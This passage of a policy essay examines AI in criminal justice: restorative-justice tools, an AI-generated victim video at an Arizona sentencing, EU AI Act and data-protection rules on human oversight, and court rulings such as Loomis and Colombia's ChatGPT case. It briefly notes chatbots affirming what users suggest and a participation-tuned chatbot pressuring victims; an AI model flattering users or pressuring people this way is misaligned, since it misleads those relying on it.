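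AI seems more useful for the work around these conversations. It could translate leaflets, put legal information into plain language or organise the facilitator's notes. One facilitator in Shapland and colleagues' study had started using printed question cards with some young people, who could point to a question instead of speaking. Software could produce similar cards for a particular case. But restorative discussions are confidential, so a service would need to know who else could read anything a participant typed into a chatbot.

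I would be a mistake to let a chatbot take the consent itself.

A chatbot can record that the householder clicked "yes", but it may not detect that her husband is answering for her. If a service tuned its chatbot to raise participation rates, the chatbot could put people under the pressure that the rules forbid.

### The meeting

At the meeting, the facilitator agrees on ground rules with the participants, makes sure both sides get to speak, and calls breaks when emotions become intense. Under the rules, neither a participant nor the facilitator should dominate, and the facilitator must end the meeting if someone's safety requires it. A Finnish facilitator, for example, seats anyone who might become aggressive at the back so that everyone else can leave the room easily.

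AI could interpret between languages, take notes or watch for signs of trouble. Ponce-López, Escalera and colleagues (2014) tried to make the last of these possible in *Non-Verbal Communication Analysis in Victim-Offender Mediations*. They recorded 26 real mediation sessions in Catalonia with cameras that also measured depth. From the recordings and some background information, they derived 36 features for each party, such as where people looked, how much their hands moved and how often they interrupted. They then trained several standard classifiers to predict ratings of how receptive each party was, how much agreement the session reached, and "satisfaction", with best accuracies of 79%, 79% and 86% respectively.

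These figures are less impressive than they sound:

- The mediators supplied the ratings. "Satisfaction" meant how far the agreement met the mediator's expectations, so the system never learned whether victims were satisfied.
- Only four of the 26 sessions brought victim and offender together. The others were separate meetings with the mediator.
- There were just 28 samples, so a single extra correct prediction raises accuracy by nearly four percentage points.
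- The researchers tried six classifiers in four set-ups. Accuracy for satisfaction ranged from 21% to 86%, and the headline figure is the best of the 24 results.

Language models might do something similar by labelling the emotions in what people say. This seems to be untested in restorative meetings, and even if a label were correct, the facilitator would still have the harder task of judging what the emotion meant. The householder's anger may mean that the meeting is going badly, or that she is finally saying what she came to say. Participants might also hold back if they knew that software was scoring them.

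### Apologies

Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, built ApoloBot to handle apologies on Discord, a chat platform whose communities are run mostly by volunteer moderators. When one member harms another, the moderator uses the bot to mute the offender, and the bot opens a private thread with each member. If the victim asks for an apology, the bot tells the offender that a suitable one could end the mute early. The offender writes an apology, the moderator reviews it, and the bot passes it to the victim, who decides whether to accept it. If anyone declines or time runs out, the mute continues.

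Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators, six of whom then installed the bot for four weeks. Only two used it, because the others had no suitable cases. One of the two said people who had apologised went back to treating each other normally, whereas after an ordinary mute they tended to stay unfriendly. In another community, members wrongly believed the bot was collecting everything they wrote, and some still resisted it after moderators corrected this. Moderators also worried that an apology delivered by a bot would seem insincere, and that a victim who asked for one and heard nothing back could be hurt again.

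Doan and Seering did not interview victims or offenders, so we don't know whether the apologies meant anything to the people who received them. The offender also had a reason to apologise even if he wasn't sorry. Offenders awaiting sentence have a similar incentive, which is one reason a victim may want to hear an apology in person and ask questions about it.

People wrote every word of the ApoloBot apologies. With a chatbot, the burglar could produce a moving letter in seconds without thinking about the householder. The letter might be better written than his own, but it would give her little evidence that he understood what he had done. This is an argument rather than a finding, because there seems to be no published study of how victims in restorative processes react to AI-written apologies.

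Offenders should be allowed some help with their letters. One Scottish facilitator told Shapland and colleagues that most of her clients have difficulty communicating, and facilitators already help people to express themselves through letters, pictures and crafts. A burglar who works out what he wants to say and has AI correct the spelling has still written an apology. During preparation, the facilitator could ask him to explain the letter in his own words. If he can't answer a simple question about it, he isn't ready to send it. The facilitator could also make sure the householder knows what help he had.

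### Agreement and follow-up

An agreement should come from the participants' own ideas as far as possible. Facilitators should step in only if the participants ask, or if a term is clearly disproportionate, unrealistic or unfair, and in that case they must explain and record their reasons. The participants may also decide that the conversation was enough and that they need no agreement.

AI could write up the terms in plain language, or check whether the burglar could afford the repayments on his wages. It should probably not make the first proposal. If software suggests £400 and 20 hours of gardening, the burglar and the householder may both treat this as standard, and she may never mention that she really wants her grandmother's ring back. The Council of Europe commentary advises facilitators to limit their own suggestions to avoid pressuring people, and the same caution makes sense for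 software.

Sometimes the outcome affects the criminal case. When a judge refers a case to a restorative process before sentencing, the judge still decides what happens after the agreement, so the arguments for a human decision-maker in court also apply here. The facilitator may report the steps taken and the outcome, but not what people said or how they behaved. Sending the court an unedited automatic summary of the meeting would break this rule. The EU rules that cover such software may also depend on whether a restorative process counts as alternative dispute resolution.

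Facilitators in Shapland and colleagues' study contact participants within about a week of the meeting, or sooner if someone is in custody, and call again a few weeks later. Software could easily track the burglar's payments and notify the householder when each one arrives. The first call is harder to automate because its purpose is to find out whether anyone is distressed or afraid, and people don't always admit that when asked.

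### Could AI widen access?

Many victims who might want a restorative process never get one. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, many countries lack the capacity to offer it to everyone. Scotland's government promised in 2018 to make it widely available, when provision was patchy and aimed mostly at young offenders. Without an imperfect AI service, these victims may get no service at all. A facilitator in Northern Ireland made a similar point about cautious professionals who turn victims away, asking, "What are the risks of not doing it, even if it is risky".

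Human facilitators also vary. Langford (2025), in *The facilitator's role in shaping the restorative justice narrative*, cites research in which some facilitators controlled the discussion and its outcome, which the standards tell them to avoid. A fair assessment would compare AI with the facilitators people actually get.

This is a strong argument for using AI to find cases, translate and handle paperwork, which leaves facilitators more time for people. It also supports using tools like ApoloBot for minor online conflicts. One moderator, whose team had burned out from talking through disputes, saw the bot as a way to resume those conversations.

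The argument is weaker for burglary, and weaker still for violence. If a meeting run by software goes wrong, the victim is harmed again, and there may be nobody to take her into another room. A shortage of facilitators is also only part of the problem, because AI facilitators would not help victims whose cases officials never refer. Governments might even treat cheap software as a reason not to train more human facilitators.

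There is very little direct evidence, and there seems to be no study comparing AI facilitators with human ones in criminal cases. Stephens (2025), in *AI and Community Mediation*, gathered the views of six experts and called the subject "unexplored terrain". The only systems with results are a bot that two online communities used and a set of classifiers tested on 28 samples. Triggiano, who directs a university restorative justice centre, argues in *What restorative justice teaches us in an age of artificial intelligence* that restorative justice requires presence and vulnerability. Many practitioners would probably agree, but nobody has tested how much a victim loses when the facilitator is a machine. Small trials on low-stakes disputes, with a person ready to take over, could start to test this if researchers ask the victims.

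### Who may speak for a victim?

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, after nine relatives and friends had spoken, Pelkey's family played a video of him that they had made with AI. His sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write her own statement and decided to give him a voice instead. The figure in the video explained that it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas, "In another life, we probably could have been friends," and spoke of forgiveness. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes the video as probably the first such statement in a US court.

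The judge, Todd Lang, sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, although prosecutors had asked for nine. His remarks, quoted in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), show how easily a family's view of what a victim would say can be mistaken for the victim's own. Lang accurately told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". He then contrasted their demand for the maximum sentence with Pelkey's wishes: "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". But both views came from the family, since Pelkey himself had not asked for anything.

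On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but ordered a new sentencing. It found that the video was unreliable and had unfairly influenced the judge. The video presented its statements as Pelkey's own, but the court described the thoughts it depicted as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". Horcasitas's lawyer had also argued that his client had no meaningful chance to rebut it. According to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), prosecutors were appealing to the state Supreme Court at the end of October.

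The family also has a serious case. Arizona gives victims wide freedom in how they address the court, the video was open about being AI, and the family's lawyer argued that it represented Pelkey's character accurately. Wales responded to the complaint that it was too emotional by saying, "good. That was the point". If a grieving sister may cry in front of a judge, it is hard to see why she may not show a moving video. The better objection is that the video presented Wales's words as her brother's. She knew him well and may have been right about what he would have said, but he could not confirm it.

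Wales could have taken part in a restorative process without the video. Participants include those harmed by a crime, who can be relatives, and families of murder victims sometimes meet the killer to learn how the person died. She could have described her own loss and said that she believed her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas. Horcasitas could then have asked her why. An avatar's answers to such questions would be invented and attributed to Pelkey, who never had the chance to agree to this or to withdraw.

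If a burglary victim cannot face the burglar, she might have an AI voice read out a letter she wrote. Unlike a victim who has died, she can check the words, change them or stop the reading, so the statement remains hers.

The same question arises after mass violence, when truth commissions and similar bodies collect testimony from many survivors. Impunity Watch's *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* (2025) is an early overview of how AI might affect this work. Software could search thousands of statements for one missing person's name far faster than staff could. Using it to fill gaps in the record with invented testimony from the dead would be much more dangerous, because people who deny the atrocities could use the invented statements to cast doubt on the real ones.

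## What does legislation require of the people who decide and oversee?

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, will require a court to put a trained person in charge of its AI tools. EU law does not yet require this. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the burglary case, the deployer of the risk assessment tool might be the court, the police or the probation service. The Act puts few duties on the judge personally and mostly requires these organisations to ensure that somebody can disagree with a system's output.

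Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that an automated score can count as such a decision even if a person acts on it.

### Which tools are high-risk?

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Courts may use these systems, but only if the provider and the deployer meet extra requirements. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and two entries cover most justice tools:

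- Point 6(d) covers tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk that a particular person will offend or reoffend. Criminal courts count as law enforcement authorities here.
- Point 8(a) covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these entries to many examples.

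| What the tool does | Class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a defendant's risk of reoffending | High-risk | It profiles a person |
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | High-risk | It interprets the law and applies it to the case |
| Picks precedents to fit the facts of a case | High-risk | It helps apply the law to the case |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk | It assesses substance, even if court staff check it later |
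| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt | The task is narrow and preparatory |
| Polishes the style of a finished judgment | Exempt | The judge has already done the work |
| Lists facts that a judge's draft fails to address | Exempt | It does not suggest how to resolve them |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered | It does not interpret facts or law |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not covered | It organises material without evaluating it |

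Article 6(3) exempts a tool on the list from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from past decisions, or does preparatory work. The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. According to Cooley, a law firm, the Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but the EU's legislators refused.

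A tool that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, cannot be exempted from the high-risk category. A reoffending score does this, so it is always high-risk.

The European Commission classifies a tool by the purpose its provider intends, so requiring a judge to approve the output does not take the tool out of the high-risk class. This seems right, because judges approve nearly everything that leaves a court, and an exemption for approved output would have left point 8(a) covering almost nothing. Because the class depends on intended purpose, a tool built to draft judgments also stays high-risk even if the judge always decides the case before opening it.

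The line between organising evidence and evaluating it is less convincing. The draft accepts that a tool which summarises or selects the key arguments from a transcript may be high-risk, but it puts timeline tools outside the rules altogether. Choosing which events belong in a timeline is also selection, and a timeline can mislead a judge by omission just as a summary can.

Whether point 8(a) applies also depends on who is using the AI. A court-appointed psychologist reporting on the burglar may be using it on the court's behalf, so the point can apply. It does not apply to the burglar's lawyer, who acts for him. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation using a general-purpose tool, such as a chatbot, for a high-risk purpose can become its provider in law. A court whose judges drafted rulings with ChatGPT might then have to produce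 technical documentation and declare that the system meets the Act's requirements, which few courts could do.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Commission's draft treats an arrest on reasonable suspicion, or a conviction, as supplying those facts. A prison tool that predicts reoffending from criminal records, violence in custody or socio-economic data is therefore high-risk under the draft, not banned. But the facts behind an arrest concern a past crime, and the tool predicts whether the person will commit another. On the draft's reading, the ban hardly affects courts, prisons and probation services, because nearly everyone they score has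 been arrested or convicted.

All these classifications are provisional. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

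### What must an overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
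- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do all of these things. It does not require anyone to override a score, or to spend a minimum amount of time considering whether to. A system could meet every item on the list even if its overseer accepted every recommendation without reading it.

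The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. The requirement does not apply to bail scores or draft judgments.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A court would probably not meet the authority requirement if it gave this job to a junior clerk who could not question a judge's reliance on the tool. Support should presumably include enough time, though this is not in the article.

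If the probation service runs the risk assessment tool, it must assign an overseer, perhaps a senior officer. The judge who receives the score has no role under Article 26(2), and can reject the score only because judges are free to weigh what is put before them. Naming the judge as overseer would give the judge a role under the Article, but a ministry that trains judges in how to treat a score comes close to telling them how to decide. The sensible arrangement is probably for an official to tell the judge about the tool's known errors and for the judge to decide the case.

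The Act also does less than it did to secure the judge's training. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to support the development of such knowledge, with no guarantee that any individual would reach a particular level. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26(2) remains, but it protects only cases where the assigned overseer gets involved.

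No article of the Act expressly bans automated judgments. Recital 61 reserves final decisions for people, but a recital explains a law and creates no duties of its own. The stronger obstacles to an AI judge are the right to a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and each country's own rules about who may act as a judge.

### What must the deployer assess and explain?

Under Article 27, public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A court buying software to draft judgments would have to set out how it will use the software and how often, whom this is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. It would also have to describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then have to notify the authority that supervises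 AI systems.

This may be the Act's most useful duty for anyone who wants to know what "a human in the loop" means in a particular court, because the court must describe the arrangement before anything has gone wrong. However, the assessment covers the system as a whole and won't show whether the burglar's judge read the file. Article 27 also doesn't require the court to publish all of it. Under the 2026 amendments, courts can reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment and fill in a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office will design, possibly with an automated tool. This saves work but also makes copying standard answers easier.

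Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what part the high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The burglar would probably get reasons from the judge anyway, but Article 86 would add an account of what the score contributed to those reasons.

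Article 86 covers a decision that the deployer takes. This wording leaves a gap when the probation service runs the tool and the judge orders detention, because the service did not take the decision and the court arguably did not deploy the tool. A court that requests a score for its own use could also count as a deployer. That reading fits the article's purpose better, but no court seems to have tested it.

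### When do these duties start?

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published and that the others were still in development.

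The new date covers classification, Article 14, Article 26 and Article 27. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system that a provider put on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a company could sell its first scoring tool in November 2027 and go on selling identical ones. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so a court could use an exempt tool until then without assigning anyone to oversee it under Article 26(2).

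This gives providers a reason not to change old tools. A provider that redesigned a biased score in 2028 would have to meet all the requirements immediately, while one that kept the biased version could wait.

The right to an explanation is in a chapter that the postponement did not affect, so the date of 2 August 2026 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still stands. But the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act apart from the bans, and every tool now in use counts as an older system. On a literal reading, nobody can yet use the right against an unchanged tool. A court might prefer a more generous reading.

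### Does a restorative agreement count?

Suppose the burglary happened in an EU country. With a facilitator's help, the burglar and the householder agree that he will repay her, and a judge later takes the agreement into account at sentencing. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's draft discussion of dispute resolution mentions restorative justice, so the following analysis is not settled law.

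The European Commission considers an AI tool used in alternative dispute resolution high-risk only if the outcome of the process has legal effects for at least one party. The tool must also be intended to help the body running the process interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts.

The burglar's agreement probably doesn't meet the first condition. The draft treats voluntary agreements as having no legal effects in themselves, and any effect on the burglar's punishment comes from the sentence, which the judge is still free to decide. The answer would change if a court made the agreement enforceable, as EU rules allow for civil mediation. It might also change in a country where the prosecutor must drop the charge once the burglar has paid.

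Most of the tools a facilitator might want do not meet the second condition either, because translating a letter or tracking repayments does not involve applying the law. Software that proposed a sum based on what courts usually award would come closer to meeting it.

Other entries in Annex III could still catch some restorative tools:

- If the judge commissioned a report from the restorative service, software that evaluated the case for that report might count as assisting the court.
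- If police used a reoffending score to choose who hears about restorative justice, point 6(d) would apply, whatever happened at the meeting.
- If software inferred participants' emotions from their faces or voices, it would fall under a separate entry for emotion recognition.

A provider must classify its product before selling it, when it cannot know which agreements a court will enforce. A cautious provider would treat a tool that applies the law as high-risk, or exclude enforceable agreements from the tool's intended uses. Under 2025 changes to the EU's rules on consumer disputes, parties must also be told about any automated decision-making and may ask for a human to review the outcome. These rules do not cover cases between offenders and victims.

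### When is a score itself the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

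The GDPR would apply if the householder sued the burglar for the cost of her window. When courts, police and prosecutors process data to deal with crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises such decisions. That law must give the person at least a right to human intervention, and it is needed even if the burglar consents to the decision.

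The Court of Justice's December 2023 decision in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* made it much less certain that a judge's signature keeps a decision from being solely automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers took the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

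The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning, and that a narrow one would leave applicants unprotected, because the lender could not explain a score it had not produced and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. Article 86 leaves a similar gap when one body runs the tool and another decides.

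The same argument could plausibly apply to a risk score that a judge usually adopts, because the wording of the Law Enforcement Directive is close enough. If that argument succeeded, the score would be unlawful unless legislation authorised it and gave the burglar a right to human intervention by whoever produced the score. The judge's later review might not be enough, just as a bank clerk's review was not enough in *SCHUFA*.

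There are good arguments for treating judges differently from banks. A bank can refuse a loan without hearing the customer, but a judge must hear the defendant and give reasons, and the decision can be appealed. The law also gives the judge an independent duty to decide, which a loan officer does not have. These differences matter if judges perform that duty, but much less if a busy court detains everyone with a high score after a two-minute hearing.

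The rate of agreement alone cannot show whether judges are following the score or reaching the same decisions independently. Suppose a judge detains 95 of the 100 defendants with the highest scores. If judges who had never seen the scores would have detained 93 of them, the scores and the judges' decisions probably reflect the same facts, such as a long criminal record. If they would have detained only 60, the score accounts for many of the detentions. A defendant who relied on *SCHUFA* would need such a comparison, but courts rarely collect the data for it.

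The Court went further on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. The burglar would learn from such an explanation that his score would have been medium instead of high without the old conviction that a clerk attached to his file by mistake. He could then point out that the conviction belonged to someone else.

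Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The change would help banks, and perhaps online arbitration companies, whose power to decide comes from a contract. It would do little for courts, which rely on legislation. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. That position is only a step towards negotiations with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment still apply.

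### How do other laws define the human's part?

The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Organisations may now take most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

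The same test applies to police and other law enforcement bodies. They can sometimes withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement.

The word "meaningful" improves on a bare requirement for a human, because it rules out someone who merely clicks "approve". The Act does not say how much more is needed, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count. A minister could use that power to require reviewers to read the file, or to declare that a quick look at the score is enough. The European Commission's draft sets a stricter standard for tools that flag departures from past decisions. Under that standard, "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must cover the material behind the original decision as well as the tool's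 result.

Virginia's House Bill 1642, enacted in 2025, sets a simpler rule for criminal cases. It covers decisions from pretrial release and prosecution to sentencing, parole and rehabilitation. The judicial officer or other person charged with making each decision must make it, and a human decision-maker must be involved. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction in any way the law already permits.

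A judge who looks only at the burglar's score and signs the order has arguably complied with Virginia's law, since a human was involved and formally made the decision. Under the UK test, that involvement may not have been meaningful. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself may have been the decision. The judge's conduct would not necessarily breach the AI Act's oversight rules, provided that a competent overseer could have stepped in. Virginia's law does have the practical advantage of naming the person who must decide. A defendant's lawyer can ask that person in open court what the score was and how much it mattered, although courts' own policies may affect what the judge has to disclose.

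The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is more general. It binds only states that ratify it, and they choose how to carry it out. They must ensure transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risk. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". That phrase plainly includes a bail order that a judge signed after reading a score. Unlike the GDPR, the convention therefore doesn't require people to show that the human did too little in order to challenge a decision.

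## What rules have courts set for judges who use AI?

Legislation gives little guidance on how a judge should treat an AI system's output once it is in the case file, so courts have written their own rules. In the best-known ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges at sentencing to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method, provided they also received a list of the score's weaknesses. More recent rules mostly cover judges' own use of chatbots.

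### Loomis and the secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report cautioned that such scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation,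 citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked to be resentenced, arguing that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had found a death sentence unfair because the judge relied partly on information that the defence never saw. Loomis said he could not check his score either, because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret.

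The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. Loomis had the same report as the judge, and it listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 arrests. He could correct any wrong answer or argue that other facts showed the score was inaccurate.

In the burglary case, this would catch the old conviction that a clerk attached to the wrong man's file. It would not help if every answer were right but the formula gave too much weight to, for example, the burglar's age. The EU's top court later required more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ruling that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data.

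Secrecy also made it harder to resolve Loomis's complaint that COMPAS took his sex into account, because the two sides could not agree on how it did so. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, whichever side was right about the method. It had refused a brief from Northpointe about the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called that refusal a mistake and wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

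The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when asking whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not be the determining factor. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Finally, any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that:

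- Northpointe does not disclose how the tool weighs its factors
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring
- Northpointe developed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing

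The court expected officials to update these warnings as new research appeared.

### Does a warning secure independent judgement?

The warnings are probably not enough by themselves. A judge learns from them that the score may be wrong, but not how much to discount it. Suppose a Black defendant scores eight. The judge knows that some studies have raised concerns about race, but not whether to treat the eight as a seven or a four. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, but that figure doesn't identify which cases.

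The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help decide whether the burglar can live safely under supervision, but if he can't, the usual alternative is prison, so the score also influences whether he is locked up. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to make the rule clearer by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. However, two judges could give the score the same weight, and one could call that considering it while the other called it relying on it.

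Requiring independent reasons is more useful, because a higher court can read them. But a long criminal record both raises the score and justifies a heavier sentence, so a judge who just followed the score can usually give other reasons. Suppose the burglar's record would support a sentence of two to four years, and the judge was inclined towards two until seeing the high score, then chose four. The written reasons could be sound without revealing that the score had added two years.

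The judge who sentenced Loomis had never seen the warnings, because the Supreme Court had not yet written them. The court upheld the sentence anyway, partly because the judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be true, but people are bad at judging what they would have thought without a piece of information, especially when someone is appealing against their decision.

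Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least make them engage with the warnings. A stronger rule would require judges to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, so that a higher court could compare it with the final sentence.

### Colombia's ruling on a judge who consulted ChatGPT

Unlike the judge in Loomis, who received the score in a report, a Colombian appeal judge chose to consult AI. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, concerned an autistic boy whose mother wanted his health insurer to waive the fees for his care and pay for his transport. A municipal court found largely in the boy's favour in December 2022. The following month, the appeal judge upheld the decision and copied ChatGPT's answers to four questions into the ruling.

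One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from therapy fees. ChatGPT answered yes and cited a 2015 law. The Constitutional Court also found that the boy was exempt, but it relied on two other laws and a decree. When the court's staff asked ChatGPT the same question more than a year later, it answered that the rules could vary by country.

The Constitutional Court had to establish whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided the case, and concluded that the judge had. In the ruling, the judge stated a position, identified the constitutional rules and a matching precedent, and resolved the dispute before turning to ChatGPT. The use of AI therefore did not invalidate the ruling. The judge had protected the family's privacy by leaving personal details out of the questions to ChatGPT, but had not fully met the transparency and responsibility requirements.

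The order of paragraphs in a ruling is weak evidence of the order in which a judge thought, because a judge could consult ChatGPT first and mention it last. It is more reassuring that the municipal court had already reached the same result.

Using a chatbot to confirm a decision may also be less useful than it seems. Three of the four answers began with "yes", and Prince notes in *AI and the evolving risks to justice* that AI platforms can be too ready to affirm what users suggest. A judge could better test the decision by asking the chatbot for the best argument on the insurer's side.

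For future cases, the court held that a judge breaches their legal duties by doing any one of the following:

- using AI for reasoning that a judge may not delegate
- concealing the use of AI from the parties, which makes it harder for them to contest the ruling
- failing to check rigorously the information on which the ruling relies
- failing to protect privacy and personal data

Judges may not delegate to AI the work of interpreting the facts and evidence, giving reasons, or deciding cases. They may use it for administration, managing documents, supporting their work, and correcting or condensing text. They must not enter non-public case data into a privately owned system such as ChatGPT.

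The transparency duty requires judges to tell the parties that AI was used, what it was used for, and where its output appears in the ruling. Judges must also understand the tool well enough to explain it. The court acknowledged that this checking could add to judges' workloads.

The court also extended the ruling's effects beyond the family's case and ordered the judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to issue guidance within four months. The council announced the ruling to judicial staff nationwide in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

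Enforcing the test will be difficult because, as the Corte Constitucional observed, the public had learned of judges using ChatGPT only when the judges said so. The court could review this judge's use of ChatGPT because the judge disclosed it. A judge who had pasted in the same answers without mentioning ChatGPT would have behaved worse and might never have been caught.

### What court policies regulate

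Many courts have issued general policies instead of waiting for a complaint. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued detailed guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). The October 2026 position statement accompanies this guidance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). The Supreme Court of the Philippines adopted a framework in February 2026, which Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026) summarises. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, issued Resolution 615 in 2025.

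| | England and Wales | Colombia | Philippines | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Determining the outcome or displacing a judge's reasoning | Interpreting evidence, giving reasons, deciding | Serving as the sole basis of a decision | Deciding without a judge's review; predicting crime from personal traits |
| Verification | Judge approves every output and reads the underlying documents | Judge checks rigorously | Staff remain accountable for all outputs | Judge checks and revises |
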